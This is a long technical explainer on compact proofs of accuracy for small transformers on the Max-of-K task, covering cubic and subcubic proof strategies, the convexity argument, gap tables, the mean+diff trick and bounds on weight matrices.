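The cubic proof covers all 16.8 million lists by testing only those that contain at most three different numbers: the max token, the query token and one other number, which may appear more than once. Gross and colleagues call these lists pure sequences. The list 40, 62, 3, 0 is not pure, because it contains two numbers, 40 and 3, besides its max token, 62, and its query token, 0. The proof instead tests two pure sequences, 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0. If the model passes a slightly strict test on both, it must also give the right answer for 40, 62, 3, 0.

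The proof is called cubic because there are at most v³ ways to choose three tokens. The exponent stays at 3 however long the lists are, whereas the number of lists grows as v^K. The guarantee is weaker in exchange, since the proof certifies an average accuracy of 95.3% for the models trained on lists of four, and their true average is 99.92%.

Gross told Filan that this step needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. That token happens to be the maximum, and the proof can treat everything else as error. The proof does not assume that larger tokens get more attention or that the model copies what it attends to, because the program C reads the five matrices entry by entry.

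### Why averages alone prove nothing

Fix a max token m, a query token q and one wrong answer w. The logit difference for w then has three parts. The direct path contributes an amount that depends only on q, m and w, so C can look it up. The other two parts come from attention, one through the positions (PVOU) and one through the tokens (EVOU). The part that comes from the tokens, which we can call the token effect, is an average over the places in the list, weighted by attention. The number being averaged at a place that holds token t is

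value(t) = EVOU[t, w] − EVOU[t, m]

Negative values favour the right answer and positive values favour the wrong one. If the maximum is 63 and the wrong answer is 62, the value of 63 is −21.7 and the value of 62 is +21.7 in a model with average margins.

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged. If we subtract the smallest number from all of them, the results are all zero or more, so their weighted average is too. The original average is therefore at least the smallest number. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the upper limit.

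This fact alone gives only the 0% bound mentioned earlier, because it allows any attention weights. For a list that contains 62 and 63, it limits the token effect to +21.7, as if the model gave all its attention to the 62.

In the real model, the list determines the weights. Before softmax divides by the sum, a place i that holds token t has a raw weight of

e^(EQKE[q, t]/√d) × e^(EQKP[q, i]/√d)

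The first factor depends on the token and the second on its position. A 63 next to a single 62 always gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the 62, apart from the effect of position. The model can therefore produce only a finite number of weightings, at most one for each list. Gross and colleagues needed a relaxation that covers all these weightings, with a worst case that is easy to find and not much worse than what a real list can produce.

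### Why a mixed list lies between two pure ones

Suppose two places in a list hold tokens x and y, both smaller than the maximum. If the other tokens stay fixed, the token effect of the list always lies between its value with x in both places and its value with y in both places.

In an example with invented numbers, two places hold the max token, with a combined raw weight of 12 and a value of −20. Token x has a raw weight of 3 and a value of 5, and token y has a raw weight of 1 and a value of 10. The place factors are all equal, so we can ignore them for now.

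| Other two places | Sum of weight × value | Total weight | Token effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | −240 + 15 + 10 = −215 | 16 | −13.4 |
| x and x | −240 + 15 + 15 = −210 | 18 | −11.7 |
| y and y | −240 + 10 + 10 = −220 | 14 | −15.7 |

As expected, the mixed list falls between the two pure ones. The list with two copies of x is the worse pure list, even though y has the higher value, because each x takes three times as much attention as a y would and so draws more attention away from the max token. C can't find the worst token by the highest value alone or the highest attention alone.

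Gross and colleagues prove the general statement by comparing signs. Write A for the sum of weight × value over the fixed places and B for their total weight, so that A = −240 and B = 12 in the example. Let x have weight p and value vₓ, and let y have weight r and value v_y. Subtract the token effect of the mixed list from that of the list with two copies of x, and multiply by both denominators, which are positive and so leave the sign unchanged. After cancellation, what remains is

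G = A(r − p) + B(p·vₓ − r·v_y) + 2pr(vₓ − v_y)

Comparing the mixed list with the list that has two copies of y gives the same expression with x and y swapped. This reverses the sign of every term, so the result is −G. Either one of the lists with a repeated token is worse than the mixed list and the other is better, or G is zero and all three lists have the same token effect. In the example, G = 480 + 60 − 30 = 510, which is positive, so the list with two copies of x is worse than the mixed list.

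The sign of G also shows which of two tokens is more dangerous. The fixed places in the example have an average value of −20. Token x is 25 above this average and has a weight of 3, which gives a product of 75. Token y is 30 above it and has a weight of 1, which gives 30. These products account for most of G. The small remaining term, −30, comes from the two extra tokens competing with each other for attention. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs*, describe this as sorting the tokens by a score that combines how bad it is to attend to a token with how much attention it gets.

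There is also a shorter way to see why the result holds. In the table, the sum for the mixed list (−215) is halfway between the sums for the two pure lists, and so is its total weight (16). Its token effect is therefore a weighted average of the other two, with their total weights, 18 and 14, as the weights:

(18 × (−11.7) + 14 × (−15.7)) / 32 ≈ −13.4

The simple fact about averages is useful if we average over whole lists instead of single tokens. If the two places receive different amounts of attention, the mixed list's token effect is still between those of the pure lists, but no longer halfway. When a list has three different tokens in three places, its token effect is an average over three pure lists.

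For [40, 62, 3, 0], this means the token effect lies between those of [40, 62, 40, 0] and [3, 62, 3, 0]. All three sequences have the same max token and query token, so the direct path contributes the same amount to each. For any wrong answer, if the logit difference is negative for both pure sequences, it is also negative for the mixed one.

Gross and colleagues call this property convexity, though they use the word loosely. In a convex optimisation problem, a search that makes one small improvement after another can't get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The search for the worst list is similar, because repeatedly replacing one token with another already in the list, in whichever direction makes the list worse, eventually leads to a pure sequence. The argument doesn't depend on the tokens being numbers or on the answer being the largest of them.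 Gross and colleagues say that their convexity theorems apply much more generally to tasks in which a model has to retrieve one element of a list.

### Dealing with positions and order

A position can add to the logits, through PVOU, and it can receive more or less attention, through EQKP. The proof handles these two effects differently.

For PVOU, the simple fact about averages is good enough, so C uses the relaxation from the earlier example, which gives all the attention to the worst position. A finer bound is possible, but Gross and colleagues did not pursue one because the entries of PVOU are so small.

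EQKP stays in the attention weights, so the order of the tokens still matters. With the query token fixed in the last place, a pure sequence of four numbers has at most three different orders, and C could easily test them all. Longer lists can have too many orders to test them all. For example, in a list of twenty, nine copies of one token and ten of another can fill the first nineteen places in 92,378 ways.

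Gross and colleagues proved that two of these orders are always enough. When the places before the last one are ranked by how much attention they attract through their position alone, equal tokens take up neighbouring ranks in the worst order. The max tokens therefore occupy either the places that attract the least attention or those that attract the most, and the third token occupies the rest.

The proof considers what happens when two tokens trade places. Suppose x moves from a place with factor g to a place with factor h, and y moves the other way. Let T be the token effect before the swap, and let p and r now be the token factors of x and y. The swap changes the sum of weight × value by (h − g)(p·vₓ − r·v_y) and the total weight by (h − g)(p − r). It makes the token effect worse exactly when

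(h − g) × [p(vₓ − T) − r(v_y − T)] > 0

The expression in square brackets depends on the two tokens and on T, but not on the places. Suppose that three places, in increasing order of attractiveness, hold x, y and x. Swapping y with the first x moves an x to a more attractive place, while swapping y with the last x moves an x to a less attractive one. The bracket is the same in both cases, but h − g has opposite signs. If the bracket is nonzero, one of the swaps therefore makes the list worse, so an order with a y between two x's can't be the worst one. If the bracket is zero, neither swap changes anything, so sorting the tokens into blocks doesn't affect the result.

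If a model attends most to the max token, the worst order should be the one that puts the max tokens where they attract the least attention. C tests both orders because the argument has to hold for any weights, including weights that make the model attend more to the third token than to the maximum. In such a model, moving the third token to where it attracts less attention could shift attention to a query token that is even worse.

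The argument about swaps would fail if it included each position's own effect on the logits (PVOU), because a swap could then trade that effect against the attention the position attracts. The proof therefore bounds PVOU separately. As a result, the cases it tests are not quite realistic, because C calculates the token effect with the attention weights of an actual list but bounds PVOU as if one position got all the attention.

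### Counting the lists that pass

C sorts all the lists into groups by their max token m, their query token q and the number c of places before the last one that hold something smaller than m. Every list belongs to exactly one group. For lists of four, the program works as follows:

1. Go through every max token m from 0 to 63, every query token q from 0 to m, and every possible c. If q is smaller than m, c can be 0, 1 or 2, because the max token has to appear somewhere before the last place. If q equals m, c can also be 3.
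2. For each third token smaller than m, test the pure sequence that contains c copies of it. The test is passed if the upper limit on the logit difference is negative for both orders. Let n be the number of third tokens that pass. (If c is 0, there is no third token and only one list to test.)
3. Add C(3, c) × n^c to the count of correct lists. Here C(3, c) is the number of ways to choose c places out of three. For lists of length K, it becomes C(K − 1, c).
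4. When all the groups are done, divide the count by 64⁴.

The formula in the third step follows from the result about mixed lists. If each of n third tokens passes when it fills all c places, then any mixture of those tokens also passes. There are C(3, c) ways to choose the places and n^c ways to fill them.

For example, the group of lists with max token 10, query token 4 and c = 2 contains 3 × 10² = 300 lists, because there are ten numbers below 10. If every choice of third token passes except 9, C certifies 3 × 9² = 243 of these lists using only ten tests.

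The group that contains 40, 62, 3, 0 has max token 62, query token 0 and c = 2. Its 62 tests cover 3 × 62² = 11,532 lists. The test for 61 might well fail, since it sets two copies of 61 against a single 62. The list 40, 62, 3, 0 would still count as correct, because 40 and 3 pass.

Gross and colleagues describe the proof more simply in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post that accompanied the paper of the same name. They say it groups lists by their max token, their query token and the largest other number. This description fits the trained models well, because the largest other number usually takes most of the attention that the max token doesn't get. But the program does not assume this. If some small number caused a model to make mistakes, the test for that number would fail and C would leave out the lists that contain it.

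For lists of four, the proof tests 178,816 combinations of max token, query token, c and third token, each in at most two orders. This replaces testing all 16,777,216 possible lists, about 94 times as many. The advantage grows quickly with list length. For lists of twenty, there are about 1.6 million combinations and 2¹²⁰ possible lists.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) also groups inputs by the max token and the query token, but uses the grouping to estimate a model's accuracy without a proof. ARC describes the method as a very rough counterpart of the cubic proof that approximates the errors instead of bounding them.

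### Keeping the cost cubic

Gross told Filan that he found the proofs by first deciding how long they should be. If the length can be cubic in the vocabulary size, C can distinguish cases by three tokens at a time, and different parts of the calculation can use different sets of three. One part can check every combination of max token, query token and third token, and another can check every combination of max token, query token and wrong answer. The max token is always one of the three. The model receives its numbers in one-hot form, so there is no reason to expect in advance that what is true of one max token will be true of another.

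The program has to consider four tokens in all, because the test of a pure sequence involves a wrong answer as well as the max token, the query token and the third token. Going through all four together would take v⁴ steps. C avoids this by working out parts of the answer beforehand and storing them:

- For each max token and query token, it finds the wrong answer that the direct path favours most over the right one, and stores the difference.
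- For each max token and attended token, it finds the wrong answer with the highest value, including the position effect, and stores that value.
- For each max token, query token, third token and c, it calculates the attention weights in both orders.

The first two steps each take about v³ operations, since each checks v wrong answers for v² pairs of tokens. Multiplying the five matrices beforehand takes about v²d operations, which is less than v³ because d is smaller than v. The third step covers about v³K combinations, and each one needs a softmax over K places. To finish each test, C multiplies the K attention weights by the stored values, adds up the results and adds the stored number for the direct path. The total is therefore O(v³K²) operations.

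The results about mixtures and order still hold when C uses these stored values, because those results apply to any numbers that depend only on which token is in a place. Each stored value is at least as high as the true value for any particular wrong answer, so if the test comes out negative, the logit difference is negative for every wrong answer.

C can be more precise for lists with c = 0, which contain only the max token and the query token. There are only 2,080 of these lists, so C goes through all the wrong answers for each one separately and uses the same wrong answer in every part of the sum.

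Gross and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) floating-point operations. Brute force takes about 1.1 trillion by the count above, over 30,000 times as many. Having fewer cases accounts for only a factor of 94. Most of the reduction comes from using stored results, so that a test takes fewer than 200 operations on average, compared with about 67,600 for a single run of the model.

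### Where the proof loses accuracy

The proof leaves out about 770,000 lists that an average model answers correctly. Every simplification described so far can contribute to this.

If one order of a pure sequence fails, C treats the other orders as failures too, even though the model may get some of them right. This probably lowers the accuracy bound only slightly, because position matters only when a list is already close to the borderline.

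Choosing the wrong answer separately for each part of the sum can cost much more. Take a list with two 62s, one 63 and a small query token, in a model with the average slope. The 63 gets 63% of the attention and the two 62s get 37% between them. Suppose that in the row of EVOU for 63, the closest wrong answer is 50, which is 7 logits behind. In the row for 62, the strongest wrong answer is 62 itself, which is 21.7 logits ahead of 63. C combines the two:

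0.63 × (−7) + 0.37 × 21.7 ≈ +3.6

The test fails, even though no single wrong answer has a logit difference this high. The answer 62 has the difference calculated earlier, −5.7. If 50 and 63 have roughly equal logits in the row for 62, the difference for the answer 50 is about −4.4, so the model would get the list right by more than 4 logits. The direct path can increase the discrepancy further, because C uses a separately chosen wrong answer for that path too.

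Gross and colleagues reduced this loss where doing so took little computation. In the code shown in their slides, they add the position effect to the values of the tokens before looking for the worst wrong answer, and they explain in a comment that this avoids pessimizing too early. The worst case for a given place then at least uses the same wrong answer for both the position and the token. Using a single wrong answer throughout would remove the problem completely, but C would have to repeat every test for each of the 63 wrong answers, and the amount of computation would grow as v⁴.

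The counting rule then multiplies the effect of each failure. In the example with max token 10, the third token 9 fails when there are two copies of it. Only three lists in the group contain two 9s, but C also leaves out the 54 lists that contain one 9 and one smaller number, even though a single 9 takes less attention from the max token than two do. One failed test therefore removes 57 lists from the count. If a single 9 never causes an error, the model gets at most three of those lists wrong.

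As a rough calculation, suppose that for every max token and query token, the test fails when there are two or three copies of the number just below the maximum, and passes otherwise. Only 6,300 lists are of the kind that fails, but the counting rule would leave out about 768,000 lists. The bound would then be 95.4%, almost exactly the average that Gross and colleagues measured. Real models will not follow this pattern exactly, and some will fail in other cases, particularly when the maximum is very small. Still, a few thousand near-ties could account for nearly the whole gap between the bound and the true accuracy, even if the model gets most of them right.

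To recover these lists, C could test mixtures such as one 9 and one 2 directly instead of inferring the result from the pure sequences. Doing this for every pair of third tokens would require checking combinations of four tokens, which for lists of four numbers is as many cases as brute force.

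## The subcubic proofs: checking pairs of tokens

Testing mixtures of tokens directly would give a higher bound but a longer proof. Gross and colleagues mostly looked for shorter, "subcubic" proofs, whose length grows more slowly than v³, and tried to lose as little of the certified accuracy as possible. Their basic subcubic proof takes about 2²¹ (2 million) operations, compared with 2²⁵ (34 million) for the cubic proof. For the models trained on lists of four, it certifies an average accuracy of 70.2%, while the cubic proof certifies 95.3%.

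### What the program can no longer do

A subcubic program can't go through v³ cases, so it can't test all the pure sequences. It also can't take v steps for each of v² pairs, because that totals v³ steps. The cubic program did both when it computed attention weights for every triple and searched all the wrong answers for every pair.

With 64 tokens, a loop over pairs has 4,096 steps and a loop over triples has 262,144. The new program can loop over pairs a few times, and it can multiply out the five matrices, which takes about v²d steps. But it can only check two tokens at a time, and it has to use the worst case for how the pairs combine.

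### Lists with only two different tokens

The subcubic proof merges the query token and the third token of a pure sequence, so the attended tokens in each case are some copies of the max token and some copies of one other token.

The query token still determines how much attention each token receives, so C still uses the query token's row of EQKE. But C no longer tracks what the query token contributes when the model attends to it. For the list 40, 62, 3, 0, C uses the attention scores for query token 0 but treats the last place as if it held a different, more harmful number. This is another relaxation, since no real list can have two different numbers in its last place.

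With only two different tokens, finding the worst order becomes simple. Write A for the share of attention that goes to the max token m, and t for the other token. The token effect is

A × value(m) + (1 − A) × value(t)

The order of the list affects this only by changing A. If t favours the wrong answer more than m does, the worst order makes A as small as possible by putting the max tokens in the places that attract the least attention. Gross and colleagues prove that swapping the two tokens makes the list worse exactly when it moves the one with the higher value to a place that attracts more attention. In the cubic proof, a swap could also shift attention towards or away from the query token, and C had to test two orders. Here the values of m and t determine which order is worse.

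### Taking attention and value from different tokens

Gross and colleagues explain in their slides that calculating the cubic proof's combined score for attention and harm exactly takes too much compute for a subcubic proof. The score depends on the max token, the query token and the token being ranked, so C would need it for every triple.

C therefore finds the worst attention and the worst value separately, even if they belong to different tokens. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two max tokens had a combined weight of 12 and a value of −20. Token x had a weight of 3 and a value of 5, and token y had a weight of 1 and a value of 10. The token effect was −11.7 with two copies of x and −15.7 with two copies of y. C now uses an imaginary token with the weight of x and the value of y:

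(12 × (−20) + 6 × 10) / (12 + 6) = −10

This is worse than either real list, but still negative, so the test would pass.

The paper only sketches the proof that this is valid, but the argument is short. Suppose the tokens other than m all come from some set of allowed tokens. Let R be the logit difference for the strongest wrong answer in the row of EVOU that belongs to m. Let S be a number at least as large as any logit difference in the rows of the allowed tokens. For every wrong answer,

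token effect ≤ A × R + (1 − A) × S

In a model that copies correctly, R is negative. S is positive, so the right-hand side increases as A decreases, and C only needs the smallest possible A. C computes it by putting the max tokens in the positions where they receive the least attention and giving every other position the highest attention score of any allowed token.

To find S, C subtracts the lowest entry in each row of EVOU from the highest. This difference doesn't depend on the max token, so C can compute it once per row and reuse it. But this amounts to assuming that the right answer always has the lowest logit in the row. In the mainline model, the difference is typically about 43, roughly twice the average margin of 21.7.

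### Leaving out lists with a close runner-up

If the allowed tokens included every number below the maximum, this test would nearly always fail, because C would have to assume that all the other places get as much attention as the runner-up could, and that attending to them is as harmful as possible. So the proof sets a gap, g, and treats all lists whose other tokens are at least g below the max token as a single case. If any other token, including the query token, is closer than g to the max token, C counts the list as wrong without testing it.

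This is the first step in the proofs that uses the order of the numbers. For each query token, C goes through that token's row of EQKE once and records the highest attention score among the tokens from 0 up to each number. For any max token and gap, C can then look up the worst score instead of searching for it. The result is valid for any weights, but it is only useful because these models give more attention to larger numbers.

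A small gap is enough in these models. At full attention, the mainline model typically has a margin of at least 7 logits. Gross and colleagues compare this with how much a single smaller token could reduce it, which is roughly 43 divided by the attention ratio. The reduction is about 13 logits for a token one below the maximum, 1.1 for a token three below, and 0.3 for a token four below.

Several smaller tokens worsen the result more than one does. The following table shows A × R + (1 − A) × S for lists of four, with R = −7, S = 43 and the average slope of 1.236 per step. It leaves out the direct path and the effects of position.

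| Numbers smaller than the maximum | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | −2.6 | −5.6 | −6.6 | −6.9 |
| two | +4.3 | −3.1 | −5.8 | −6.6 |
| three | +16.3 | +3.1 | −3.6 | −6.0 |

The test passes if the final total is negative, so a list with three smaller numbers needs a wider gap than a list with one. The proof therefore uses a separate gap for each combination of max token, query token and number of smaller tokens. (This number now includes the query token if it is smaller than the maximum.)

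The list 40, 62, 3, 0 belongs to the group with max token 62, query token 0 and three smaller tokens. If g is 4, the allowed tokens are the 59 numbers from 0 to 58. There are three places where the 62 could be, and the other two places before the query token can each hold any allowed token, so a single test covers 3 × 59² = 10,443 lists. The cubic proof used 62 tests for this group, which contains 11,532 lists. (The published pseudocode has 58 in place of 59, which leaves out one allowed token and can only lower the bound.)

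Over all groups, C needs at most 6,301 tests, compared with 178,816 combinations in the cubic proof. However, each test counts either all the allowed lists in its group or none. The cubic proof can leave out a single problematic number and keep the others. The subcubic proof must either widen the gap, which removes every number near the maximum, or give up the whole group.

### What the gap costs and how to choose it

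It is easy to work out how many lists a gap leaves out if g is the same for every group. Take any list whose smaller numbers are all at least g below the maximum, and lower each copy of the maximum by g − 1. The maximum is still the largest number, and the result is a list of numbers from 0 to 64 − g. Every list of such numbers comes from exactly one original list. Apart from a few lists that repeat a single small number, the share of lists that remain is therefore

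((65 − g) / 64)⁴

| Gap | Share of lists that remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 6 | 72% |

These percentages are upper limits on the bound, since C can still fail some of the remaining lists. The same gap excludes a larger share of longer lists, because more numbers can fall too close to the maximum. For lists of twenty, a gap of 2 leaves 73% of the lists and a gap of 4 leaves 38%.

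A good g is just wide enough for the test to pass, so Gross and colleagues look for the smallest gap at which the model answers every list in the group correctly. The simplest version of this search takes longer than the brute-force proof, though they expect it would be easy to speed up. They don't count the search as part of the proof, for the same reason they don't count the work of finding a singular value decomposition. The proof only has to store the table of about v²K gaps and run the test for each.

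By the theorem, the program's output is a lower bound on accuracy for every possible table of gaps, so the proof is valid even if the table is wrong. If a gap is too small, the test fails and C counts none of the lists in that group. If the gap is too large, C leaves out some lists it could have certified.

In the mainline model, the gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them leaves out about 6.9% of lists, slightly more than a gap of 2 for every group would. The average bound of 70.2% is almost 30 percentage points below the models' true accuracy. So if the mainline model is representative, most of the lists the proof fails to certify are far enough from a tie but belong to groups that fail the test.

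Gross and colleagues sketch, but have not implemented, a way to recover some of the lists with a close runner-up. C would store the worst effect of each smaller token for each max token, with separate entries for tokens inside and outside the gap. It would also store how much the attention scores of neighbouring tokens differ, and sort the query tokens by how strongly they make the model prefer larger numbers. Building each of the main tables would take about v² steps.

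The gap also makes it harder to adapt the proof to log-loss. When the score is accuracy, C can give the lists it leaves out the worst score, zero. Log-loss has no fixed worst value, because the penalty depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a proof would need a separate upper bound on the loss for these lists.

### Fitting in the direct path

The direct path is a small part of the model, but its effect on the logit difference depends on the query token, the right answer and the wrong answer. To combine it exactly with the max token's row of EVOU, C would have to add two rows of 64 numbers for every pair of max token and query token. This is one of the order-v³ computations that the proof has to avoid.

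The proof in the paper's main text first takes the worst direct-path contribution over all query tokens, then adds it to the max token's row. The sum no longer depends on the query token, so C needs to compute it only once for each of the 64 max tokens.

The basic algorithm in the appendix separates the tokens differently. For each query token q, it takes the highest entry in the corresponding row of EU and subtracts the lowest. Call the result D. C adds D to every test with that query token, whatever the right and wrong answers are. If P is the most that any position can add to a wrong answer through PVOU, the complete test is

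D + P + A × R + (1 − A) × S < 0

(Lists that contain only the max token don't need this relaxation. There are only 64 of them, so C can check every wrong answer for each.)

A large D can easily make the test fail. When nearly all the attention is on the max token, the other terms add up to about −7 plus the small position effect, so the test fails if D is larger than about 7, however wide the gap is. The entries of EU average about 2.5 in absolute value. A row that contains both 2.5 and −2.5 has a D of at least 5, and the extremes of a row are further apart than its typical entries.

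For many lists, the direct path is much less harmful than adding D implies. When the maximum is 63, for example, the path's bias toward large answers tends to help the right answer, but C still adds D as if that bias helped a wrong one.

### The mean+diff trick

Gross and colleagues recover much of this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. It applies to a sum of two functions that share a variable,

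f(x, y) + g(y, z)

where we want the minimum but can only go through two variables at a time. (Here g is a function, not the gap.) The simplest approach is to minimise f and g separately and add the results. This is valid, but the two minimums may need different values of y, which can't happen in the real sum.

The trick is to average g over z, which gives a function ḡ(y) that no longer depends on z, and to move this average over to f:

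min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

The inequality holds because the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same quantity, and the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minimums. Each part on the right involves only two variables.

Suppose y has two possible values. For one, f is 0 and g is 10 plus or minus 1, depending on z. For the other, f is 10 and g is 0 plus or minus 1.

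| | f | g | ḡ | f + ḡ | g − ḡ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first value of y | 0 | 9 or 11 | 10 | 10 | −1 or +1 |
| second value of y | 10 | −1 or +1 | 0 | 10 | −1 or +1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1. With the trick, the minimum of f + ḡ is 10 and the minimum of the remainder is −1, which add up to 9. C needs an upper limit on the logit difference, so it uses the same inequality for maximums. In this example, the true maximum is 11, the separate maximums add up to 21, and the trick gives 11.

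The trick helps when g varies a lot with y but only slightly with z. It can also make a bound worse. Suppose f is always 0, and g is either 0 or 20 for the first value of y but always 0 for the second. The true minimum is 0, and minimising f and g separately also gives 0. With the trick, ḡ is 10 for the first value of y and 0 for the second. The minimum of f + ḡ is then 0 and the minimum of the remainder, g − ḡ, is −10, so the bound falls to −10.

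Gross and colleagues prove that any function of y can replace the average, such as one taken from the first component of a singular value decomposition. If the remainder after subtracting this function always lies between −ε and ε, the bound is within 2ε of the true minimum. They also note that the same idea motivated moving the average positional vector into the token matrices.

In the Max-of-K proof, the direct path and the max token's row of EVOU both depend on the wrong answer. The direct path also depends on the query token, and the row also depends on the max token. Because the direct path varies with the answer but hardly at all with the query token, C averages it over the query tokens. C also averages A, the share of attention that goes to the max token, over the query tokens.

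For each wrong answer, C then adds up the average direct path, the position effect and the max token's row, and takes the highest total, so all three parts use the same wrong answer. This takes 64 steps for each combination of max token and number of smaller tokens, which is within the limit. Finally, for each query token, C adds the worst possible effect of that token's differences from the average.

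An example with invented numbers, which ignores positions, shows how this can change the outcome. Suppose the maximum is 63 and receives nearly all the attention, and the closest wrong answer in its row is 50, which is 7 logits behind. On average, the direct path adds 4 to the logit of 63, adds 2 to the logit of 50 and subtracts 4 from the logit of 0. For this list's query token, the direct path's effects are exactly these averages.

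Without the trick, D is the difference between the highest and lowest entries, 4 − (−4) = 8. The total is −7 + 8 = +1, so the test fails. With the trick, C includes the direct path's 2-logit preference for 63 over 50, so the total for the answer 50 is −7 − 2 = −9. If every other wrong answer is further behind, the test passes easily. If a query token's direct path differs from the average by up to 0.5 for each answer, the total rises by at most 1, to −8.

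The trick raises the average bound for lists of four from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the estimated number of operations stays at 2²¹, to the nearest power of two. The standard deviation of the bounds between models also falls, from 8.0 to 3.3 percentage points. The improvement in the average bound is smaller for longer lists. For lists of twenty, it rises from 48.6% to 56.1%.

To use this trick, the person designing the proof only has to notice that the direct path's output changes much more from one answer to another than from one query token to another. C needs no information about what the direct path is for.

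### One hundred variants

Gross and colleagues did not settle on a single subcubic proof. Every version uses the same gaps and the same way of counting lists, but there are three places where they could choose between methods:

| Choice | Number of options | What the options are |
|---|---|---|
| Combining attention, EVOU, PVOU and the direct path | 2 | With or without the mean+diff trick |
| Bounding the direct path | 5 | Two multiply out EU in full, and three estimate its largest differences without doing so |
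| Bounding the attention scores | 10 | One uses the full matrix EQKE, and nine use an approximation to it plus a limit on the error |

The options can be combined freely, so there are 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 subcubic proofs. Adding brute force and the cubic proof gives the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues report.

They included some options only for comparison. For instance, once C has multiplied out EU, it can use the largest difference in each row, or the largest difference in the whole matrix for every query token. The second option never gives a tighter bound.

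All the variants are valid for any weights, so a researcher can run several on the same model and keep the highest bound. The different combinations matter mainly because of how much computation they require. With the triples gone, most of the remaining work is in building the matrices. Multiplying out EQKE, EVOU and EU takes about 1.3 million of the basic proof's roughly 2 million operations, counting the multiplications and additions in each matrix product.

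## Cheap bounds on the weight matrices and why their errors compound

To build the table EU for the basic subcubic proof, C multiplies a 64 × 32 matrix by a 32 × 64 matrix, which takes v²d, or 131,072, multiplications. Gross and colleagues looked for ways to bound EQKE and EU without computing all their entries. This works fairly well for EU, which is a product of two matrices, but it works for EQKE, a product of four, only if C multiplies some of them together first. If C handles all four separately, the average bound for lists of four falls from 67.5% to 31.6%.

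The proofs require three different levels of computation. The last column of this table shows how much computation each level would take for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and internal vectors of width 1,000.

| Growth rate | What C does | Max-of-4 models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| v²d | builds the full token-by-token table | 131,072 | 2.5 trillion |
| vd² | multiplies an embedding by Q or K, but never builds the table | 65,536 | 50 billion |
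| vd | reads each matrix without multiplying any of them together | 2,048 | 50 million |

Even 2.5 trillion operations is very little compared with running a large model on every possible input. When Filan asked what was wrong with multiplying the matrices out, Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even in large networks. But larger networks have non-linear steps between their matrices, so there is no single product to compute, and a proof has to bound how the errors in one part affect the next. In Max-of-K, the researchers can forbid C to multiply the matrices and still do the multiplication themselves to see how far off each bound is.

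### Keeping the main part and bounding the rest

Because EQKE is very close to rank one, C can keep a rank-one part of it exactly and only bound the remainder. Finding the rank-one part takes about vd² steps, since EQKE is the product of a 64 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 64 matrix. The split is valid whatever part C keeps, because the remainder is defined as the rest of EQKE.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so C needs to bound the spread of each row of the remainder, which is the row's largest entry minus its smallest. If every spread is at most B, the max token's lead over any other token is at least its lead in the rank-one part minus B/√32. C subtracts B/√32 from the rank-one lead in every test.

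One way to find B is to use σ, the largest singular value of the remainder. Multiplying a vector by the remainder makes it at most σ times as long. A vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere has length √2, and multiplying the remainder by it gives the difference between entries i and j in every row, so no spread can be larger than √2 × σ.

For an average model σ is 13, so two scores in a row could differ by

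√2 × 13 / √32 = 3.25

This is more than two and a half times the average step of 1.236 between neighbouring tokens. The difference would be this large only if the remainder had just two nonzero entries, about 9.2 and −9.2, in the same row. If the same remainder were spread evenly over all 4,096 entries, no two scores in a row would differ by more than about 0.07. The singular value is the same in both cases, so C has to cover the worse case.

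To make up for a loss of 3.25, C would have to widen a gap of 4 to about 7. The share of lists that remain would then fall from 83% to 67%.

The proof that uses only singular values for the QK circuit certifies an average accuracy of 28.4%, compared with 70.2% when C multiplies out the whole matrix. The loose limit on the remainder probably explains only part of this drop. Gross and colleagues fitted a trend line to proofs that use this limit, and on that line a model with average singular values has a bound of about 56%. The 28.4% proof probably also omits the mean+diff trick.

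### The max row-diff trick

A different method gives much better limits. Suppose C wants to bound the spread of row r in a product AB. The difference between two entries in that row is

(AB)[r, i] − (AB)[r, j] = Σₖ A[r, k] × (B[k, i] − B[k, j])

The expression in brackets is the difference between two entries in row k of B, so its size is at most the spread of that row. Therefore

spread of row r of AB ≤ Σₖ |A[r, k]| × (spread of row k of B)

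Gross and colleagues call this the max row-diff trick. C computes the spread of each row of B once, which takes about vd steps for a 32 × 64 matrix. It then reuses those 32 numbers for every row of A, which takes about vd more steps, without computing any entry of AB.

The trick gives up any information about whether the terms reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose a row of A is (2, −1) and the first row of B is (3, 1, 2), which has a spread of 2. Here are two possible second rows for B, both with a spread of 4:

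| Second row of B | Row of AB | True spread | Limit from the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 1) | (6, −2, 3) | 8 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 |
| (4, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 |

The limit is exact in the first case and eight times too high in the second.

These methods for bounding matrices don't depend on the task. Gross told Filan that he had wondered whether they were specific to Max-of-K, but that exactly the same methods worked in two later projects. One studied networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the other studied a more general family of operations from group theory.

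### The direct path

For the direct path, A is the embedding E_q and B is the unembedding U. The trick can be applied alone or combined with mean+diff. In the combined version, C averages the rows of E_q, multiplies the average by U exactly, and uses the trick only for each token's difference from the average. The exact part covers most of the direct path's output. C can also use a leading singular component instead of the average. These methods give an average bound of 63.3%, about 7 points below the basic subcubic proof, and reduce the computation for EU from v²d to vd.

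Singular values alone are almost useless here, giving an average bound of 3.38 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, because errors in the direct path go straight into the logits. In the basic test, a direct-path allowance above about 7 makes the test fail. EU's entries average 2.5 in size and it has at most 32 nonzero singular values, so the largest must be at least 28. If C applied the √2 × σ limit to the whole of EU, the allowance would be at least 40.

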